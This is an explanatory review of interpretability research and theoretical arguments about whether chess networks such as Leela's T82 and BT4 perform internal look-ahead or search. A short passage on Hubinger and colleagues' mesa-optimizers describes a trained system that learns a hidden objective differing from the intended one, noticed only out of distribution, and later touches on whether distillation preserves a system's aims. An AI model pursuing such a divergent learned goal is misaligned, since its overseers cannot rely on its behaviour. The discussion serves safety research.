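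Probes could read the opponent's moves, the second and fourth plies, from the network, but patching their landing squares had no significant direct effect when these differed from the player's. Jenner and colleagues, who had noticed the same for the second ply, suggest two reasons: the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, and removing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move look worse. A test that measures the drop in that move's odds may therefore miss the network's use of the opponent's moves.

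### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line. Cruz wanted to find out whether the network also represents alternatives, so he looked for positions in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to predict the next two plies of both lines with high confidence, and the relevant landing squares had to differ. Of four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

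Patching the landing square of either line's third ply often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. L12H12 carried information from the third ply to the first within each line, but did not carry significant information between the two lines.

This is evidence that the network can look ahead along two lines during one evaluation. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose move A has 50%, move B has 45% and all other moves share 5%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 before the network converts scores into probabilities, B falls to 23% and A rises to 70%, although A's own calculation has not changed. The result is consistent with a search that compares two lines, but also with two separate calculations whose scores are combined only at the output.

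The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group shown, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one main line. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching".

### A rating for every layer

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 sometimes attended to the winning line in positions where the network chose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such failures by reading out a move choice after each layer of T82, from layer 0 to layer 14. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the normal policy output. Each version then played 400 games against every other version and against the Leela policy from DeepMind's tournament, whose rating of 2292 fixed the rating scale.

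| Move choice read out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, barely changes between layers 5 and 10, and then climbs by nearly 1,200 points. The top-rated move can also change from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the top-rated moves were queen moves at the input, captures in the early layers, a losing queen check at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only after that, with a final probability of 88%. The second rise in strength begins at about the depth where Jenner and colleagues found information moving from the third ply's square to the first's.

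### Solutions that the last layers drop

In many puzzles, the right move is the network's top choice after some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution after being given the first move.

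In one example, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and mate with a rook on the next move. The sacrifice is the top-ranked move from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57%. In the final output, its probability falls to 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%. The value output also reflects the win only after the sacrifice is played, when Black's estimated chance of winning rises from 8% to 99%.

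A move can also rank first in a middle layer for simple reasons, so its rank there doesn't prove that the network calculated it. Most solutions to forgotten puzzles are checks or captures, which the early layers tend to favor. The queen sacrifice already had a probability of 63% after layer 0, too early for the mechanism that the other studies describe.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests to check this. Patching the landing squares of later moves had an unusually large effect in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. A probe located the third ply's landing square with 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Among puzzles that showed the patching effect and had the right move in first place after layer 13, cutting the one L12H12 connection removed that move from first place in 29.9%, while cutting all the head's other connections did so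 in 9.8%. Cutting the L12H12 connection together with the matching one in a second head did so in 44.4%.

These are minimum estimates, because information can take other routes. Look-ahead clearly supports the right move in many forgotten puzzles, but the tests do not show that the network needed look-ahead in most of them.

### Steering against safe moves

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chooses a quiet move in 68% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a general preference for safety, which would be sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins.

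To measure such preferences, they used terms from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. If *c*(*s*) is the score of position *s*, and *s*<sub>*m*</sub> is the position after move *m*, then the preference of layer *ℓ* is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where *π*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>(*m*) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to the move. This is the average change in the feature if the program samples its move from that policy. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and cared less about creating threats.

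The researchers then calculated how to change the network's numbers to strengthen each preference, and pushed them in the opposite direction. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13. It raised the share of 10,000 ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Pushing the numbers in random directions helped far less.

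The result supports the safety explanation, but besides restoring lost solutions, the intervention also solved 34% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. A push towards aggressive moves will help on puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices. Better puzzle scores also do not show that steering improves play, since training BT4 on puzzle solutions raised its puzzle scores but made it much worse at chess.

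### The training target was right

A network trained on search results might drop a winning sacrifice because the search would have done the same. Miłosz and colleagues pointed out that a search that finds a sacrifice late may still give most of its visits to another move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by running Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that produced T82's training data.

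On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution, and the solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network's target would have been almost exactly right. The failure therefore comes from what the network learned from other positions. These puzzles are easy for a search because the replies are forced and the network already predicts the continuations, so the results do not refute the general concern about visit counts.

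Leela's final layer improves the policy overall, adding about 600 Elo points, but makes it miss some winning sacrifices. On solved puzzles, the full network is closer to the search's target than the layer before it in 93% of cases. On forgotten puzzles, the earlier layer is closer in 77.5% of cases.

Even a short search recovers many of the forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often Leela played the solution's first move in these puzzles when its search used either the normal policy or the policy read out after layer 13.

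| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks of different sizes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the steering and look-ahead tests only on T82, so there is less evidence for why the failures happen than that they happen.

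### Separate calculations for separate moves

The studies of T82 began with a guess about which squares and heads would matter, whereas *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines each part of BT4. Lin and colleagues trained simpler modules to reproduce each part's output, using only a few active *features* at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as one that activates wherever the opponent has a knight. The reproduction is imperfect, and in some layers it misses more than a quarter of the variation in the original output.

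To find the features behind a particular move, the researchers removed one feature's contribution at a time and measured how much the move's probability changed. They call the most influential features the move's pathway. They then compared the pathways of the network's two most probable moves in three ways:

- *Path overlap* is the number of features that belong to both pathways, divided by the number that belong to at least one. Each pathway contains 100 features.
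- *Path cohesion* is the average relative change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier feature from the same pathway.
- *Path coupling* is the same average when the two features come from different pathways.

The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, compared with 0.17% for two random sets of features. It was 8.4% when the two moves had similar probabilities and 13.7% when the same piece made both moves. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, overlap fell to 1.6%, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%.

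The figures for these confident positions call for some caution. The network's first choice led by at least 80 percentage points, so its second had a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly study moves above 25%, because pathways for less probable moves are noisier. Some of the separation may therefore reflect poor measurements of the second move. The 8.4% overlap between closely matched moves is more reliable, and it still indicates that the network calculates the two largely in parallel.

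Parallel calculation is compatible with all three explanations. A search might evaluate several moves separately, but so might a collection of pattern detectors with one set for each move. The output design also encourages separation, since each move gets its score from its own two squares. Low coupling does suggest that the network does most of the comparison at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities.

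A case study shows how limited that comparison can be. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. A search of even one ply would find the mate, so the network cannot have been reliably checking the result of each candidate move.

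Lin and colleagues also traced the knight sacrifice on g6 through BT4. Features for the rook's later attack were active on h4, and information from them reached g6. They used a different method and found the same kind of look-ahead in a second, larger network, but only in one position.

### Evidence for look-ahead, but not for search

Leela's networks look ahead in some positions. The evidence is strongest for the T82 network in positions with sacrifices, where disturbing its representation of a later move changes its choice of first move. All the evidence comes from one family of networks, which share a design and learn from Leela's own search results. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's chess transformer may work similarly because it has a similar architecture and strength, but they did not test it.

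The case for internal search is much weaker. Cruz's two-line puzzles show that T82 can represent more than one continuation, but not that it evaluates where each one leads and chooses accordingly. Considering several replies by the opponent is also an essential part of search in chess, and this is hard to observe because all three studies of T82 selected puzzles in which the reply was easy to predict.

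A more direct test would use positions with a tempting first move that fails to only one reply. If the network rejects the move because it represents that reply, disrupting its information about the reply should make it play the losing move. In the closest experiment so far, Lin and colleagues took a position where BT4 missed a mate in one and made the network treat h7 as defended by a black rook. The probability of the queen capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This shows that the opponent's defenses affect the network's choice of move, but the network could be recognizing which squares the rook protects without representing the recapture as a move.

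## How much search a network must carry internally: the arguments

The experiments on Leela's networks cannot settle whether a network must search internally to predict a search's results. Researchers have also made general arguments about what training favors, what changes when a search runs outside the network, and how hard the games are.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Monte Carlo tree search fits this definition because it tries out moves and scores them by their average value. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not fit the definition, because its designer, rather than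 the cap itself, searched for a shape that would work.

Training is also an optimizer, because it searches possible parameters for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the network it produces a *mesa-optimizer* if that network is itself an optimizer. The definition depends on how a system works, so neither strong moves nor look-ahead along a single line is enough to show that a chess network is a mesa-optimizer.

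They are interested in the question because of AI safety. Training selects a network for its outputs and does not directly set any objective inside it. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to look for red objects instead, the difference will not be noticeable until it encounters a blue door.

### The training target is a search result

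The case for internal search can start from the training target:

1. The policy network learns to reproduce the output of a search.
2. A network that carried out a similar search would reproduce this output accurately, even in unfamiliar positions.
3. Training favors accurate networks and, among these, ones with compact solutions.
4. A search procedure is far more compact than a list of answers.
5. Training therefore favors networks that search.

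Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to support the step about compactness. Listing every turn of one long maze takes more information than describing a method that solves any maze. Chess, Go and shogi likewise have vast numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. They thought a network trained to play chess well by ordinary reinforcement learning would plausibly "have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search".

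They also give a simple model of when internal search pays. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options, so picking one move out of 32 takes five bits. Suppose a task consists of *N* situations that each need a completely different policy, and training supplies *P* bits in total. Training can spend *f*(*x*) of these on building a network that supplies *x* bits of its own in every situation. It has to divide the rest among the *N* situations, so each one receives

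$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If every bit of internal search uses up a fixed number *c* of training bits, this equals *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *c*/*N*), so internal search helps only if *N* is larger than *c*. If *c* is 1,000, for example, internal search would be a waste in a task with 500 situations but worthwhile in one with 2,000.

Under the model, the large number of positions in a board game seems to strongly favor internal search, but positions do not need completely different policies. The results on larger Hex boards showed that most of what a network learns from one position must apply to many others. The model also needs an upper limit on *x*, as Hubinger and colleagues note, because a network can do only so much computation per move. This limit is low for a network that evaluates each position once.

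A more basic objection is that features of a position may predict a search's answer without any search. This is true of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. With perfect play, the player to move loses exactly when every count is even. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two objects from the heap of 3, which makes every count even.

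A game of nim that starts with ten heaps of ten objects can reach almost 26 billion arrangements, yet the rule for winning takes only a few dozen additions. A network trained on a perfect nim search could learn this rule and match the search exactly without examining any moves. Fraenkel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, uses nim to show that a huge number of possible moves does not make a game hard, and asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. A policy network can manage without a perfect rule if it has features that predict the search's choice of move well enough, and chess has many of these.

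A search is compact to describe but slow to run, and a network with a fixed number of layers has a strict time limit. Hubinger and colleagues expect time limits to favor heuristics worked out during training over internal search, and they conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Training must also reach a search procedure through small improvements, but half of a search procedure may be useless. Learning to follow one likely line of play is easier, because this can improve some moves without the rest of a search.

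So the target gives training a reason to produce internal search only where search predicts the answers better than heuristics of the same cost.

### A search outside the network

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect *less* internal search in programs such as AlphaZero. They call it hard-coded optimization: programmers write the search themselves, and the network only supplies the judgments that the search uses. The argument runs as follows:

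1. Training produces a mesa-optimizer only if internal search improves performance.
2. In an AlphaZero-style program, Monte Carlo tree search already does much of the searching.
3. More search inside the network therefore improves performance less than it otherwise would.
4. Training is therefore less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer.

They suggest only that this might reduce the benefit of internal search. They also see it as a possible safeguard, because programmers could train a network directly to predict the intended objective and leave the optimizing to a hand-written program.

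The argument clearly fails in play if the program uses the raw network, because there is no outside search. It also fails in training, though less obviously. The policy loss compares the search's visit counts with the output of a single pass through the network, which involves no tree search. If some internal look-ahead brings that output closer to the visit counts, it lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the program will later search during its games. The third premise is true of the whole program's strength in matches, but the training loss does not measure that.

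The argument would be stronger if training adjusted the network according to the moves of the complete searching program. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as an optimizer by design, comes closer to this. Its tree search is part of how it computes its output, so training can adjust the learned parts to suit the search.

An outside search can still limit internal search indirectly, by influencing which network is chosen. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when the new one won more games with search. Designers who want many simulations per second also prefer small, fast networks, which have less room for internal computation. A network built to play alone can be larger and slower.

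The Leela project built the T82 network to guide an outside search, yet Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead within the network itself. An outside search therefore does not prevent a network from developing look-ahead. According to Sandmann and colleagues, later layers of T82 sometimes override this look-ahead. Neither study shows that T82 is a mesa-optimizer.

### What complexity theory can say about a fixed board

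Another approach is to ask how much computation good moves require. The usual theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem, so theorists generalize chess from the ordinary board to boards of any size. *Generalized chess* is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that no algorithm can therefore solve it in polynomial time. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that generalized Go is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Under Japanese rules, it is also EXPTIME-complete.

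Transformers can compute only a limited class of functions in one pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) places these functions in TC⁰, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority of their inputs. The paper attributes this limit to the highly parallel design that makes transformers fast to train. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than transformers use in practice.

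These results lead to an argument about search:

1. No polynomial-time method plays generalized chess perfectly.
2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size computes its answer in polynomial time.
3. No such transformer can therefore play perfectly on boards of every size.
4. Strong play must therefore require a search, inside the network or outside it.

The last step does not follow. A problem that is too hard for a fixed-depth network is also too hard for a search inside that network. The theorems limit what the network can achieve by any method, but they do not show which method it uses for the moves it gets right.

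The theorems also do not apply to ordinary chess. They concern perfect play in the worst case, whereas a strong player only needs good moves in the positions that arise. The generalized game drops the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the proof depends on very long games. Even for larger boards, the result for transformers covers only families in which a single efficient procedure generates the network for every board size. Networks trained separately for each size need not form such a family.

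Most importantly, a game on a fixed board is a finite problem. A table listing the best move in every position would play perfectly with a single lookup, and Hubinger and colleagues give tables as an example of a system that is never a mesa-optimizer. For chess, such a table would be too large to build. With 13 possible contents for each of 64 squares, there are about 2 × 10^71 arrangements. Most cannot occur in a game, but those that can still far outnumber Leela-CF's 191 million parameters. The practical question is how large a network must be to play at a given strength, and the theorems do not settle it.

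The mailing-list post takes the hardness of generalized chess as a sign that ordinary chess has a "large, hard core of tactics that resists simple analysis". This is a reasonable guess and is consistent with the networks' trouble with long forced mates, but the hardness proof does not establish it for an 8×8 board.

### When good moves are more complicated than the rules

Search has a clear advantage over a policy network because it needs only the rules and some way of evaluating positions, while the network has to represent the good moves themselves. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem in which this advantage is very large.

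The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. There are two actions. Action 0 shifts all the digits one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the *H*th place, for a small fee. At each step, the player earns a point if the first digit is 1. For *H* = 4, the choice looks like this:

| State | After action 0 | After action 1 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
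| 0.10110 | 0.0110 | 0.0111 | 1 |
| 0.10111 | 0.0111 | 0.1000 | 0 |

In the first row, action 1 creates an extra 1 that will earn a point when it reaches the front. In the second row, the addition carries and replaces three 1s with a single 1. The best policy takes action 1 exactly when digit *H* + 1 is 0.

A graph of the rules needs at most three straight pieces for each action, whatever *H* is. But the best action changes every time digit *H* + 1 does, so a graph of the policy has 2^(*H*+1) pieces, which is 32 for *H* = 4 and about two million for *H* = 20. A network with one hidden layer of *d* neurons can produce at most *d* + 1 pieces, so it would need about two million neurons to represent the policy exactly for *H* = 20. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of neurons must grow exponentially with *H* in any network of fixed depth, even to earn 92% of the best possible reward.

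Planning closes the gap quickly, because a program that plans *k* steps ahead and then relies on a learned value function can have a policy with 2^*k* times as many pieces as the value function. Ten steps of planning can multiply the number of pieces by about a thousand. Extra layers also help, because the limit on pieces rises to (*d* + 1)^*k* for a network with *k* layers of *d* neurons each. For *H* = 20, that limit would not rule out a network with 15 layers of two neurons each.

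However, the example depends on how the network receives the state. If its inputs were the separate binary digits, it could read digit *H* + 1 and immediately choose the best action. The policy follows a simple rule even though its graph is complicated, so the proof shows that some networks cannot represent it, not that choosing well requires search. Dong and colleagues also generated problems partly at random and often found values much more complicated than the environment's rules, which suggests that such cases are not rare. They note that the opposite can happen when parts of the environment are hard to predict but do not affect the reward.

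*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a problem that no change of input format is likely to make easy. The player sees a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables, made up of conditions that each list three options, at least one of which must hold. The player can give up immediately for half a point or set the variables one by one, earning a full point if every condition holds at the end and nothing otherwise. A circuit of fixed depth can apply these rules, but making the right first choice requires knowing whether any of the 2^*n* settings works, and 30 variables have about a billion settings. Deciding whether one works is NP-complete, so a fixed-depth network of polynomial size could always choose correctly only if TC⁰ contained all of NP, which few researchers believe.

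Choosing a good move can also be easier than evaluating a position. Feng and Zhong describe a game in which each position shows a circuit of logic gates, and each move computes the output of one gate. The player scores if the last gate outputs 1. Choosing a move is simple, because any gate whose inputs are known will do. Predicting the score requires working out the circuit's final output, which researchers believe no network of fixed depth and polynomial size can do in general. A policy network could therefore play this game perfectly while a value network of the same size failed to predict whether the player scores.

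The MuZero experiments suggest that a network can learn deep play from shallow searches, but these examples show that the finished network must also be able to represent what it has learned. No one has proved which of the examples chess or Go resembles more.

### What fits into one pass

For a particular network, arithmetic gives a firmer limit than complexity theory on how much search one pass can do. One pass through Leela-CF takes 7.6 billion operations, according to Monroe and colleagues. A search with 400 evaluations by the same network therefore takes about 3 trillion. A single pass does one four-hundredth of that computation, so it cannot carry out the same search step by step.

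Tree search is also hard to fit inside a network because it evaluates positions in sequence, using the value of one to decide which to evaluate next. Leela-CF uses all 15 of its layers for a single evaluation, so even two in a row would take 30 layers.

Leela-CF could not contain the search that produced its training data either. If the computation per evaluation is proportional to the number of parameters, that search's 600 evaluations per move by a 100-million-parameter network took about 2.4 trillion operations, more than 300 times as many as one pass through Leela-CF.

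The network could still run a smaller search with evaluations that take less computation. Monroe and colleagues also trained a test network with 4 million parameters, which takes 228 million operations per evaluation and solves 64% of puzzles, compared with 93.5% for Leela-CF's policy. One Leela-CF pass uses enough computation for 33 of these evaluations, with none left for generating the positions or comparing the results. Evaluations as crude as counting pieces take almost no computation, so the limit on computation does not rule out an internal search that uses them. Storage would not rule it out either, since each layer of Leela-CF holds 65,536 numbers and 400 chess positions have only 25,600 squares.

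The search that a network replaces should be distinguished from the search that it performs. The Hex network that matched a plain tree search replaced 10,000 simulations, but it may not have performed any. The binary rule for nim replaces a search through billions of positions without doing any searching. Match results and the exchange rate between training and search that Jones found in Hex both measure how much search a network replaces. Only a study of the network's internal calculations can show how much it performs.

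How much search one pass of a network replaces also depends on which search it is compared with. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy rated 566 Elo points below the same network with 400 simulations. One pass therefore does not replace even a short search by the same network, although it may replace a much longer search by a weaker one. Miłosz and colleagues likewise treat a Leela network's policy as an approximate record of what a search would explore, not as a search itself.

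### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, draws a distinction much like the one between performing and replacing a search. A *direct* optimizer, such as tree search, works out an answer for each new situation as it arises. An *amortized* optimizer learns from a set of solved examples to map situations straight to answers. AlphaGo combines the two by using its networks' amortized judgments in a direct search.

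With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, while an amortized optimizer only becomes a perfect predictor of the kind of answers in its training data. For example, a chess program that searches could in principle play perfectly from the rules alone, but a network trained on a fixed set of search results could at best learn to predict what that search would choose. A reader of the essay pointed out that extra computation can also produce more data, as it does in AlphaZero's self-play.

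In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortized one. Millidge thinks a powerful mesa-optimizer is unlikely to form within a single pass, because current networks have a fixed length, cannot repeat steps and have no obvious way to branch. Another reader replies that feed-forward networks can compute a wide range of functions, and that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. The compute limit supports Millidge's view for large searches, but the reader's objection could still hold for small ones.

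### Amplification and distillation

AlphaZero's training cycle has also inspired proposals for training AI on tasks too difficult for people to judge. In Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the tree search amplifies the network by making many calls to it, and training then distills the result into a new network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar cycle called Iterated Amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The paper describes this method as closely related to Expert Iteration.

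The limits of a single pass also apply to distilling an amplified system. Suppose the system combines 400 answers from a model, and a new model of the same size is then trained to give the final answer in one step. The new model cannot go through all 400 answers, so it must use a shortcut. The training data only specify what the shortcut should produce on the training examples, so different shortcuts could agree on all of these and disagree elsewhere. A commenter on Christiano's essay calls safe distillation the hardest part of the approach.

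In Go, a shortcut that wins as many games as the original search is just as good. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually judge a Go program only on its ability, not on whether its aims are right. Distilling a Go search successfully is therefore weak evidence that distillation would preserve the aims of a system that has to act on people's behalf.

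### Search written out as text

A network can do more computation than a single pass allows by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. Language models do this whenever they produce text, because each new token requires another pass, which can use everything written so far. A search written out in 1,000 tokens uses 1,000 passes through the network instead of one.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model to search in this way. They started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters that had learned chess and other board games entirely from text. It could track the position, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. They then trained it further on a mixture containing 40% search trees written out as text. The trees were up to three moves deep, with two to five candidate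 moves at each position and evaluations from Stockfish. The prompt set the depth and width of the search.

The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. It played better with larger trees, up to a depth of two and a width of four. In one position, its immediate evaluation favored a move to d6. It then wrote out its three best candidates, searched one move deeper on each, and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

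The researchers also connected the original model to an ordinary tree search program, which raised its chess rating by 68 points with 100 simulations and by 340 with 2,000. The written search doesn't need that program, but its extra strength still requires many more passes through the model per move. It is a form of search, and a reader can see which moves it considered.

This model learned to search from examples that spelled out every step, but a policy network trained on visit counts is given only the final counts and must predict them without writing out any intermediate steps.
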